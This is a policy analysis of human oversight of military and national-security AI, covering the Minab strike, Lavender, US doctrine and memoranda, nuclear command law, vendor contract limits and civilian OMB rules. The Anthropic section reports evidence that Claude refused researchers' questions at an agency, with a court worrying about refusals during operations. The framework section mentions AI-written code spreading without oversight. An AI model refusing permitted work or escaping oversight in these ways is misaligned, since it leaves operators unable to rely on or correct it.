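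The nomination then passed through several human reviews. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relies largely on Bloomberg, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. If so, one more reviewer would probably not have saved the school without checking something other than the record, such as a recent photograph, since the playground had been visible from above for years.

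### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system recommends people as targets, whereas the Minab record concerned a place. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in April 2024 in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets, according to the text republished by Progressive Hub. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. According to The Conversation, another program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to his family.

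In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, using that time to make sure the target was male. The reported error rate was 10%. According to Common Dreams, an error here means that the person was not a member of Hamas's military wing at all.

The Israeli military disputes this account of human involvement. According to a 2024 opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, it confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says the output is only advisory and humans still make the key targeting decisions. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the review times or the error rate.

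If the reported figures are roughly right, the review was cursory. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. Checking that a target was male would catch few of these mistakes, since a male civilian who shares a militant's name, for instance, would pass.

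The two sides also disagree less about whether officers made the decisions than about how carefully they made them. An officer who authorizes a bombing after 20 seconds has still made the decision, with only advice from the software. The military's statement and every detail in the article could therefore both be true. The sources said the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or the basis for the machine's recommendations, which suggests that a better interface would have changed little unless commanders had also told officers to use it.

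### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American doctrine may be moving toward less human initiative. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. The revision is unclassified but not public, so the last edition outsiders can read is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes the planned move to AI that initiates actions under human monitoring, according to the June 2026 Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It says relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply those guidelines. It holds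 commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That does not contradict the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing current practice, while the chapter describes a possible future. Nominating a target also might not count as a critical decision.

Much depends on what the AI would initiate. If it sends a surveillance drone to re-examine a warehouse, human monitoring may be enough. If it starts an attack that goes ahead unless someone objects, the software and the missile together begin to resemble an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the case for applying the directive becomes much stronger. The doctrine could therefore end up bringing some targeting software under the directive, if officials treat the combination as one system.

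### Should the standard apply to nomination?

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI, which militaries already use to identify targets, was on track to crowd out human decision-making, dpa-AFX reports. A natural remedy is to apply the human-judgment standard to nominating targets as well as to using weapons. If software largely determines what a commander sees, a rule that covers only the weapon comes too late to protect her judgment.

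The counterargument is that a new standard would be redundant because the law and military procedure already require that judgment. The laws of war require forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the US military clearly had not done so at Minab. Gross failures to verify a target can serve as evidence of a war crime, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. US commanders must distinguish military from civilian objects whether or not software proposed the target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on developing and approving targets that warns about failures of "due diligence".

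The reply is right that the law of war requires commanders to verify targets, but this does not defeat the proposal, because the law does not require engineers to build software that shows commanders how old the evidence is. Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is also optional under US doctrine. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone initiated it before the strike on Minab.

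An upstream standard would be most useful if it borrowed the directive's design and testing requirements instead of adding another signature. It could require developers to display the date and source of each record, flag conflicts between databases, test the software on sites whose use had changed, and repeat the tests after major updates. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a related proposal that the Pentagon's AI office fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, where officers use this software.

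Some of the best checks may be automated. Targeting experts have suggested comparing proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has also reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Automated checks like these can be consistent with the human-judgment standard, because a reviewer can exercise judgment only if something gives her a reason to doubt the record.

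The need for speed is a serious objection in some cases. A crew under missile attack can't research each incoming missile, and a mobile launcher may drive away while analysts argue about it. But a building doesn't move, and the United States chose when to start the war. Checking 1,000 sites, with two analysts spending an hour each per site, would have taken 2,000 hours of work, or 50 people working five eight-hour days. The collapse of negotiations did compress the planning, and surprise has military value, so delay would have done some harm, but that harm seems modest compared with hitting a school.

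Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", because a military that does not assess its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. An upstream standard could require both the features and the follow-up, but it would not provide the staff to do the checking. Central Command had reportedly cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one before the war, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site.

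## National security uses outside weapons, 2024 to 2026

The broadest American attempt to put human oversight on national security AI outside weapons lasted about nineteen months. President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. It encouraged agencies to adopt AI and directed them to protect human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety while doing so. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. President Donald Trump rescinded both on June 5, 2026.

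The framework covered AI that agencies used as part of a national security system, the legal category for government information systems used for intelligence, military and related work. The civilian AI rules exclude these systems, so the framework included a scope clause that placed every federal use of AI under either those rules or the framework. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09. Software that only recommends targets could therefore fall under the framework even where the directive excluded it.

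### What the framework prohibited

The White House barred agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised legal rights such as free speech or assembly;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer people's emotions from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff;
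- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification or admission to the United States;
- produce and circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output, without a warning that lets readers recognize this;
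- remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The entries on speech, discrimination and profiling depend on the agency's purpose, so they apply whether or not a human is involved. Tracking a protester for her opinions would breach the framework even if an officer personally approved every step.

The last four entries do concern the human role, but their requirements differ. The staff responsible for casualty estimates had to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the wording of the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles. A person had to make final immigration decisions, and a human had to stay in the loop for nuclear weapons. An intelligence report required only a warning, not human involvement.

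This variety seems sensible. An official who knows that a report came entirely from software can discount it or ask an analyst to check it, but a warning label is no use to an asylum seeker. Even for reports, the label is a fairly weak safeguard, because if an analyst copies a conclusion into her own report, her readers may never see the warning.

### High-impact uses and their safeguards

Agencies could use AI for other sensitive work if they followed a set of minimum practices. These applied to high-impact AI, which the framework defined much as the civilian rules do, but with risks to national security and international norms added. The framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of seven activities:

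- tracking or identifying people in real time, from biometric data alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect that person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights;
- determining someone's immigration classification or admission to the country;
- activities on the civilian rules' own list, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration;
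- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally become usable as weapons;
- operating malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in a way that risks unintended behavior, autonomous spread or damage to critical infrastructure;
- producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

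Two of the framework's high-impact uses partly covered matters that the weapons directive leaves out. A program like Lavender would have counted as high-impact if an American agency had run it, because it classified people as threats. The directive also excludes all cyber capabilities, but the framework at least covered the malicious software on its list.

Immigration was on both the prohibited list and the high-impact list. If a program that scored asylum applications rejected an applicant by itself, the agency was breaking the rules. If an officer made the final decision but the score significantly influenced her, the agency could use the program as high-impact AI. An officer who spent ten seconds approving each rejection would have been enough to move the program from the prohibited list to the high-impact list, so the minimum practices mattered a great deal.

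An agency first had to show in a written assessment that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and it could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It had to test the system in a realistic context, look for differences in performance between demographic groups, and get an evaluation from someone outside the development team where practicable. Operators needed training in how the system tended to fail. The framework also directed agencies to develop ways to reduce automation bias.

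The framework called for "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based decisions, with clear human accountability. Because of the "and/or", oversight alone could be enough, so an agency could have complied by keeping a human on the loop, or perhaps by having officials review decisions in batches. Like the weapons directive, the framework relied mostly on testing, training and accountability. It required a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons.

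An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for up to a year at a time, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights, create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence community also had to publish the number of waivers every year. That requirement is stricter than the rule for autonomous weapons, where the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review without publishing anything.

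The framework gave government employees, service members and job candidates two protections that nobody else got. If AI informed a decision against them, the agency was supposed to tell them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. If similar software labeled a foreign scholar a suspected terrorist, she had neither protection. She could perhaps complain to an oversight official, but only if she learned of the label. Neither she nor government personnel could sue under the framework, because a footnote said it created no enforceable rights. Secrecy explains part of the difference, since telling a real suspect about the label might ruin an investigation, but it also made errors hardest to correct for the people they could harm most.

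Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following the practices. The framework was still formally in force when the missile hit the school in Minab on February 28, 2026. It required agencies to assess the quality of the data that high-impact AI used in its operations, including whether the data came from a reliable source. This requirement addresses problems such as outdated entries in a target database. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever classed Maven as high-impact or carried out the assessment. Either the Pentagon did not comply with the framework, or its assessment missed a serious weakness in the data.

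### What NSPM-11 put in its place

President Trump's replacement memorandum, NSPM-11, has a different emphasis. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a way to give military and intelligence personnel the most advanced, secure and reliable AI while ensuring they use it responsibly. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. It does not reject oversight as such, since it also criticizes America's competitors for using AI with little regard for appropriate human oversight.

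Its main safeguard is accountability through the chain of command. Commanders, directors and agency heads at every level remain responsible for ensuring that AI use respects civil liberties and privacy law. The White House defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

Suppose an intelligence agency's software wrongly labels the scholar a terrorist. Under the framework, somebody should have tested the software for such errors, trained the analyst who used it and listed it in an annual inventory. Under the memorandum, the agency's director is accountable for any breach of the law. Directors can give orders and dismiss people, so this accountability may have more force than a checklist. But it works only if someone discovers the error and tells a superior who cares about it, which is less likely in a secret program.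 The memorandum also doesn't require anyone to look at the label before the agency acts on it.

The memorandum did order a new policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget director had 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue the policy. It was to maximize consistency with civilian rules such as budget office memorandum M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". The public record does not make clear whether the committee and the director met the deadline. The memorandum does not order anyone to publish the policy, and it called for a classified annex by the same date, so agencies may be following rules that outsiders cannot read.

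It is also unclear which rules applied during the 90 days. The memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which plainly includes the framework and might include the rules that individual departments wrote to carry it out. But the memorandum requires agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance comes out, which suggests that those policies stayed in place until then. Staff who were already trained would presumably keep their habits for at least a while either way.

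Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 weapons directive, wrote in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that he saw "more continuity than change." He thinks human responsibility is the right basis for governing military AI, and notes that experts from both parties have argued for this for years. He worries about implementation because he is not sure people will trust this White House to respect the checks that make accountability work.

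The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, was much more critical. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying lip service to rights, because the memorandum has no equivalent of the prohibited uses, the high-impact category or the minimum practices. It also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since many constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

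These two readings are fairly easy to reconcile. Horowitz mostly compares the principles, and both presidents said that humans must answer for military AI. EPIC compares the instructions, and it is right that the memorandum replaced a detailed list with a general duty. The missing policy on national security systems could narrow the gap. If it closely copies the civilian rules, a high-impact category with testing and oversight would return, and Horowitz's reading would be considerably stronger. If officials decide that little of the civilian system is appropriate for secret work, EPIC will have been right about the practice too.

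### Nuclear command

A human-control rule outlasted the 2024 framework only for nuclear weapons, because Congress had written a version of it into law. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025 became law on December 23, 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

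A positive human action is something a person must do before the weapon can go off, such as turning a key, so the principle calls for a human in the loop in the strict sense.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision as keeping final authorization firmly under human control. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the text, so it has some reason to present it favorably. The text is more modest. It states as policy that AI "should not" compromise the principle and sets out no test, reporting duty or penalty, although a president cannot rescind it by memorandum.

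The statute is also narrower than the framework's rule. The framework required a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it. Section 1638 mentions human action only in execution, although it separately protects the validation of communications from command authorities. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI in early-warning networks while urging particular care. If an AI system identified radar returns as incoming missiles and alerted the president directly, the statute's principle would be intact because she would still give the order and officers would still carry it out. But no person would have checked the alert, which the framework required. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had made the same commitment as the framework, so the military's practice may not have depended on the framework, but the review is also a policy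 document that the executive can replace.

When President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never said this before. China's official summary of the meeting included a similar statement about human control, Dawn reported. The statement binds neither government and has no means of verification. There is also no law to repeal, so it remains a public commitment, and breaking it would do either leader some diplomatic harm.

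Human control won agreement for nuclear command, but not for national security AI in general, because one person makes the decision, it almost never arises, and a mistake could kill millions of people. An agency that sorts millions of intercepted messages could not have a person review each one without losing most of the benefit of sorting them, so nuclear command is a poor model for routine intelligence work. The nuclear case does weaken the common objection that human control takes too long. Congress supported the requirement even though a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack and human control could slow the response.

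### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic tried to keep human control in military AI through contract terms. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to the company's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

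Both limits go beyond existing rules. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so "all lawful uses" would include them. The surveillance limit could also rule out surveillance that the law allows. For instance, if an agency may lawfully buy location records from data brokers, it could use software to combine them into a detailed picture of millions of people's movements. NSPM-11's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" would not obviously cover this.

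After talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, which let the Defense Department stop other companies from using Claude in their work for it. Hegseth relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts because challenges under one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), go straight to the appeals court in Washington, D.C., as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

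| | Title 10, section 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | For Anthropic, March 26 | Against Anthropic, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |
| Later position | Permanent injunction against the designation | Request for rehearing undecided as of November 20 |

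The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after designating it, which she found inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. In an early order, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation but acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

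In September the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's case under the broader statute. The government had presented evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority did not consider it necessary that Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

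The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin saw the designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that it followed from the failed contract talks. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after deployment. If that reasoning stands, the risk comes from the model's tendency to refuse some tasks, and a promise not to alter the model after delivery would not fully remove that risk.

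The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for any vendor to insist on limits like Anthropic's, though neither court had to decide whether those limits were wise or whether humans should control autonomous weapons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis rather sympathetic to Anthropic, raises the question of whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff to a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply-chain risk. It may not be, since the statute concerns manipulation of the products and data the government buys, but the court's reasoning could be applied broadly.

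On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, contractors need not remove Claude unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq.

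The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, defended the designation again on November 20. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he says that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that a supplier the department cannot use for such work is a risk to its supply chain. These restrictions are much broader than the two in Anthropic's petition, though he may have had the company's earlier or general terms in mind. The difference matters because a ban on battlefield management would obstruct a lot of ordinary military work, while a ban on fully autonomous weapons should have little effect if, as the Pentagon says, a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

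The better argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote on a company's terms of service. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether her software will work. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

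This argument supports banning remote interference much more than banning contract limits. A clause that both sides signed in advance need not surprise anyone during an operation, and the government can buy elsewhere if it dislikes the clause. But a contract covers only one supplier. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency who co-wrote Nguyen and Horowitz, concludes that Congress should set the limits. Such limits would bind every vendor and the executive branch, but his conclusion leaves open what to do until Congress acts.

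### OpenAI's narrower clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks broke down, and published part of the wording. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's systems for all lawful purposes. The systems may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules.

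OpenAI's clause therefore adds no new requirement of human control. For example, once the drone that patrols a valley for tanks has passed senior review, the directive lets it attack without an operator's approval, so the clause does not stop OpenAI's system from directing it. Anthropic's limit would have stopped Claude from doing so. Similarly, the clause does not require a person to approve a decision to put someone on a watchlist unless another rule already does.

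The clause could still have some value because it turns an internal policy into a promise to OpenAI, which could object to a breach or end the contract. The agreement also cites the January 2023 version of the directive, and OpenAI has argued that this holds the department to the policies in force at signing, even if the department later weakens them. If that reading is correct, the clause might preserve the old human-judgment standard for OpenAI's systems after a revision, though that standard does not require a human in the loop. OpenAI also relied on technical measures, including running its models in the cloud and keeping its own safeguards in place, and these may constrain the department more than the clause does.

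### Congress and the 2027 defense act

Some members of Congress have tried to settle the matter by statute. S. 4113 would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to a summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. It would also prohibit using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States without an individualized legal basis. The bill would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without appropriate human judgment and supervision" and require other AI in those weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09.

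The bill's addition of "supervision" could make a real difference, because under the directive alone a commander's judgment can end when the weapon takes off. If supervision means watching the weapon while it operates, the bill would require at least a human on the loop for lethal force. It would not extend that requirement to other government AI. For domestic monitoring, it relies on a legal threshold, which seems the better tool because having a person watch the software profile a million people would not make the profiling any more justified.

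S. 4113 is only a bill, and the annual defense authorization act is a more realistic route to enacting AI safeguards. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include such safeguards in the 2027 act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). Negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily reported on the talks in *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, so any provision in either chamber's bill could still be dropped.

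Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 3 election and will take control of the committees on January 3, 2027, Greenberg Traurig reports. If the present bills expire that day, the new leaders could write stronger limits into their own version. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Either is hard to get for a rule that restrains the military, although the nuclear provision in the 2025 act became law.

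### Software changes and Britain's JSP 936

The Pentagon's August 2026 software instruction requires human sign-off on AI-generated changes to critical code, a task well suited to human approval. The reviewer gets a specific change to specific code and can test it while the existing software keeps running. An analyst with a list of 500 suspected threats has far less to go on, and some of the threats may be urgent. Approval of code changes can still become a formality if AI produces code faster than engineers can read it.

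The instruction requires someone to approve the change when a programmer uses AI to alter a safety-critical function in targeting software, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each target the software then recommends. The person who checks the code might confirm that the program reads the database correctly without checking whether the database is up to date.

Britain took a broader approach with JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024. It applies to AI across British defense throughout a system's life, whether or not the system is a weapon. It makes designated senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and requires teams to assess ethical risks alongside safety and security. People must remain accountable for what the AI does, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop for every decision.

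The directive therefore covers a British targeting program whether or not it forms part of a weapon system. Because the directive covers so much, its duties have to be general enough for both a missile and a program that schedules repairs. The scrutiny a system gets then depends largely on how officials rate its risk, which gives a team that wants less scrutiny a reason to rate its own system low.

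## Directives for civilian agencies in the United States and Canada

Civilian agencies in the United States also rate their own systems, under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, usually called M-25-21, binds the whole executive branch, including independent regulators. Canada has a comparable rule for its federal departments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

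Canada's rule and M-25-21 both depend on how a decision affects a person, while the Pentagon's directive depends on the type of machine. Canada requires a human to make the final decision only when the likely impact is high enough, and M-25-21 does not strictly require this at any level of impact.

### The "principal basis" test

M-25-21 classifies an AI use as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on someone's civil rights or privacy, on access to things like housing, credit, jobs or government services, on health and safety, on critical infrastructure, or on strategic assets such as classified information.

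OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can presumably have more than one. If an examiner deciding a disability claim gives equal weight to the medical file and to a program's estimate of how severe the condition is, the program looks like a principal basis. The examiner's role does not take the program out of the high-impact category, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But Brookings describes the test as "the principal basis", and some agencies seem to have read it that way when they moved uses out of the higher-risk category. On that reading, the program falls outside the category if the medical file matters even slightly more.

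OMB lists 15 categories of AI use that it presumes to be high-impact. Several concern physical safety, such as medical diagnosis, traffic control and the movement of robots that could injure people. In law enforcement, the list covers identifying suspects, forecasting crime, biometric identification, social media monitoring, and decisions on bail, sentencing or parole. It also covers risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, eligibility for benefits, fraud detection in government services, and the hiring, pay and dismissal of federal staff.

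One category in M-25-21 is "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" that could seriously injure people. The memo would presumably apply if a border agency armed a robot, unless the robot was part of a national security system. A government-wide rule therefore now covers federal police weapons, which none did when the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023. The rule requires testing and oversight but does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

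The presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of these categories. An agency can concede that a program is central to its asylum process and still rebut the presumption by arguing that officers rely mainly on something else. An official must submit the argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit it at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary.

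The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that agencies must treat a hiring program that falls under the presumption as high-impact unless they document that it does not meet the definition. But in August 2026 OPM told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That could include a program that ranks 400 applicants for a manager who will interview ten. The manager may never open most of the other applicants' files, so the program would in effect have rejected them.

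### The minimum practices

If a use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven practices:

- It must test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects how the system will work in the real world. If it cannot see the vendor's code or data, it can query the system and check the answers.
- It must write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
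- It must monitor the system for changes and adverse effects, with periodic human review where feasible.
- It must train operators to interpret the output of that particular system.
- It must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- It must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
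- It must let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Oversight is the practice closest to the human-judgment standard, and it is just as open-ended. OMB asks for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" but does not define "suitable." Its one example is a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practicably wait for a person's approval. The Pentagon exempts guns that defend crewed ships from senior review, probably for much the same reason.

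Appeals go beyond the weapons model, which gives the people affected nothing comparable. But M-25-21 does not require agencies to tell people that AI played a part in a decision, and claimants who don't know this may not know what to contest. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so claimants could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

Civilian agencies let much lower-ranking officials accept the risk of an AI system than the Pentagon does. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, each time satisfying three very senior officials. For civilian AI, OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, and it encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the program's results. These officials probably understand the system best, but they also have the most reason to want it in use.

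### Waivers, pilots and exclusions

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that following it would leave people's safety or rights worse protected overall, or would unacceptably impede critical work. The same two grounds appeared in the 2024 national security framework. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by April 3, 2026. If the use was too sensitive to disclose, they still had to publish the number of requirements they had waived.

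Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. However, a pilot program can affect a person's claim, and OMB set no maximum length.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. In a footnote, OMB refers agencies to other policies for these systems, including Directive 3000.09. Software that recommends targets can therefore fall outside both rules, unless the policy that NSPM-11 ordered covers it. That policy was to follow M-25-21 where appropriate. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices for all of their AI, but the Pentagon is not. It should therefore be following those practices for any high-impact software outside national security systems,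 such as a program that screens civilian job applicants, though it does not have to list its AI uses publicly.

For benefits, the most important exclusion may come from OMB's definition of AI, which leaves out software that follows only human-defined rules. Suppose the benefits program suspends a payment whenever someone's declared income differs from her tax record by more than $500. M-25-21 would not apply to that fixed rule, however many people lost money. If the agency replaced the rule with a model trained on past cases, the memo would apply, and the program would probably be presumed high-impact.

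### What changed from M-24-10

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024 under President Biden. The new memo merged the older one's separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. M-25-21 kept most of the risk practices.

The threshold rose for the listed uses but not in the definitions. M-24-10, issued in 2024, used "a principal basis" in its definitions, but its lists of presumed uses also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. M-25-21 uses the narrower phrase, "a principal basis", in both places, so an agency can now remove a listed use from the category with a weaker argument. Accounts of the change differ because each describes one part of M-24-10. Brookings says the 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes,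 while FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that both administrations' definitions used "a principal basis".

OMB also dropped M-24-10's requirement to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and its provision giving agencies extra time to complete the required practices. *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, from the CIO Council, a group of federal technology chiefs, lists 206 extensions of up to a year in December 2024, when agencies had flagged 227 uses. If each extension covered one use, about nine in ten flagged uses had at least one practice unfinished. Many of them were probably missing only some of the practices, since agencies had by then completed impact assessments for more than 80% of flagged uses, according to the council's *AI in Action*.

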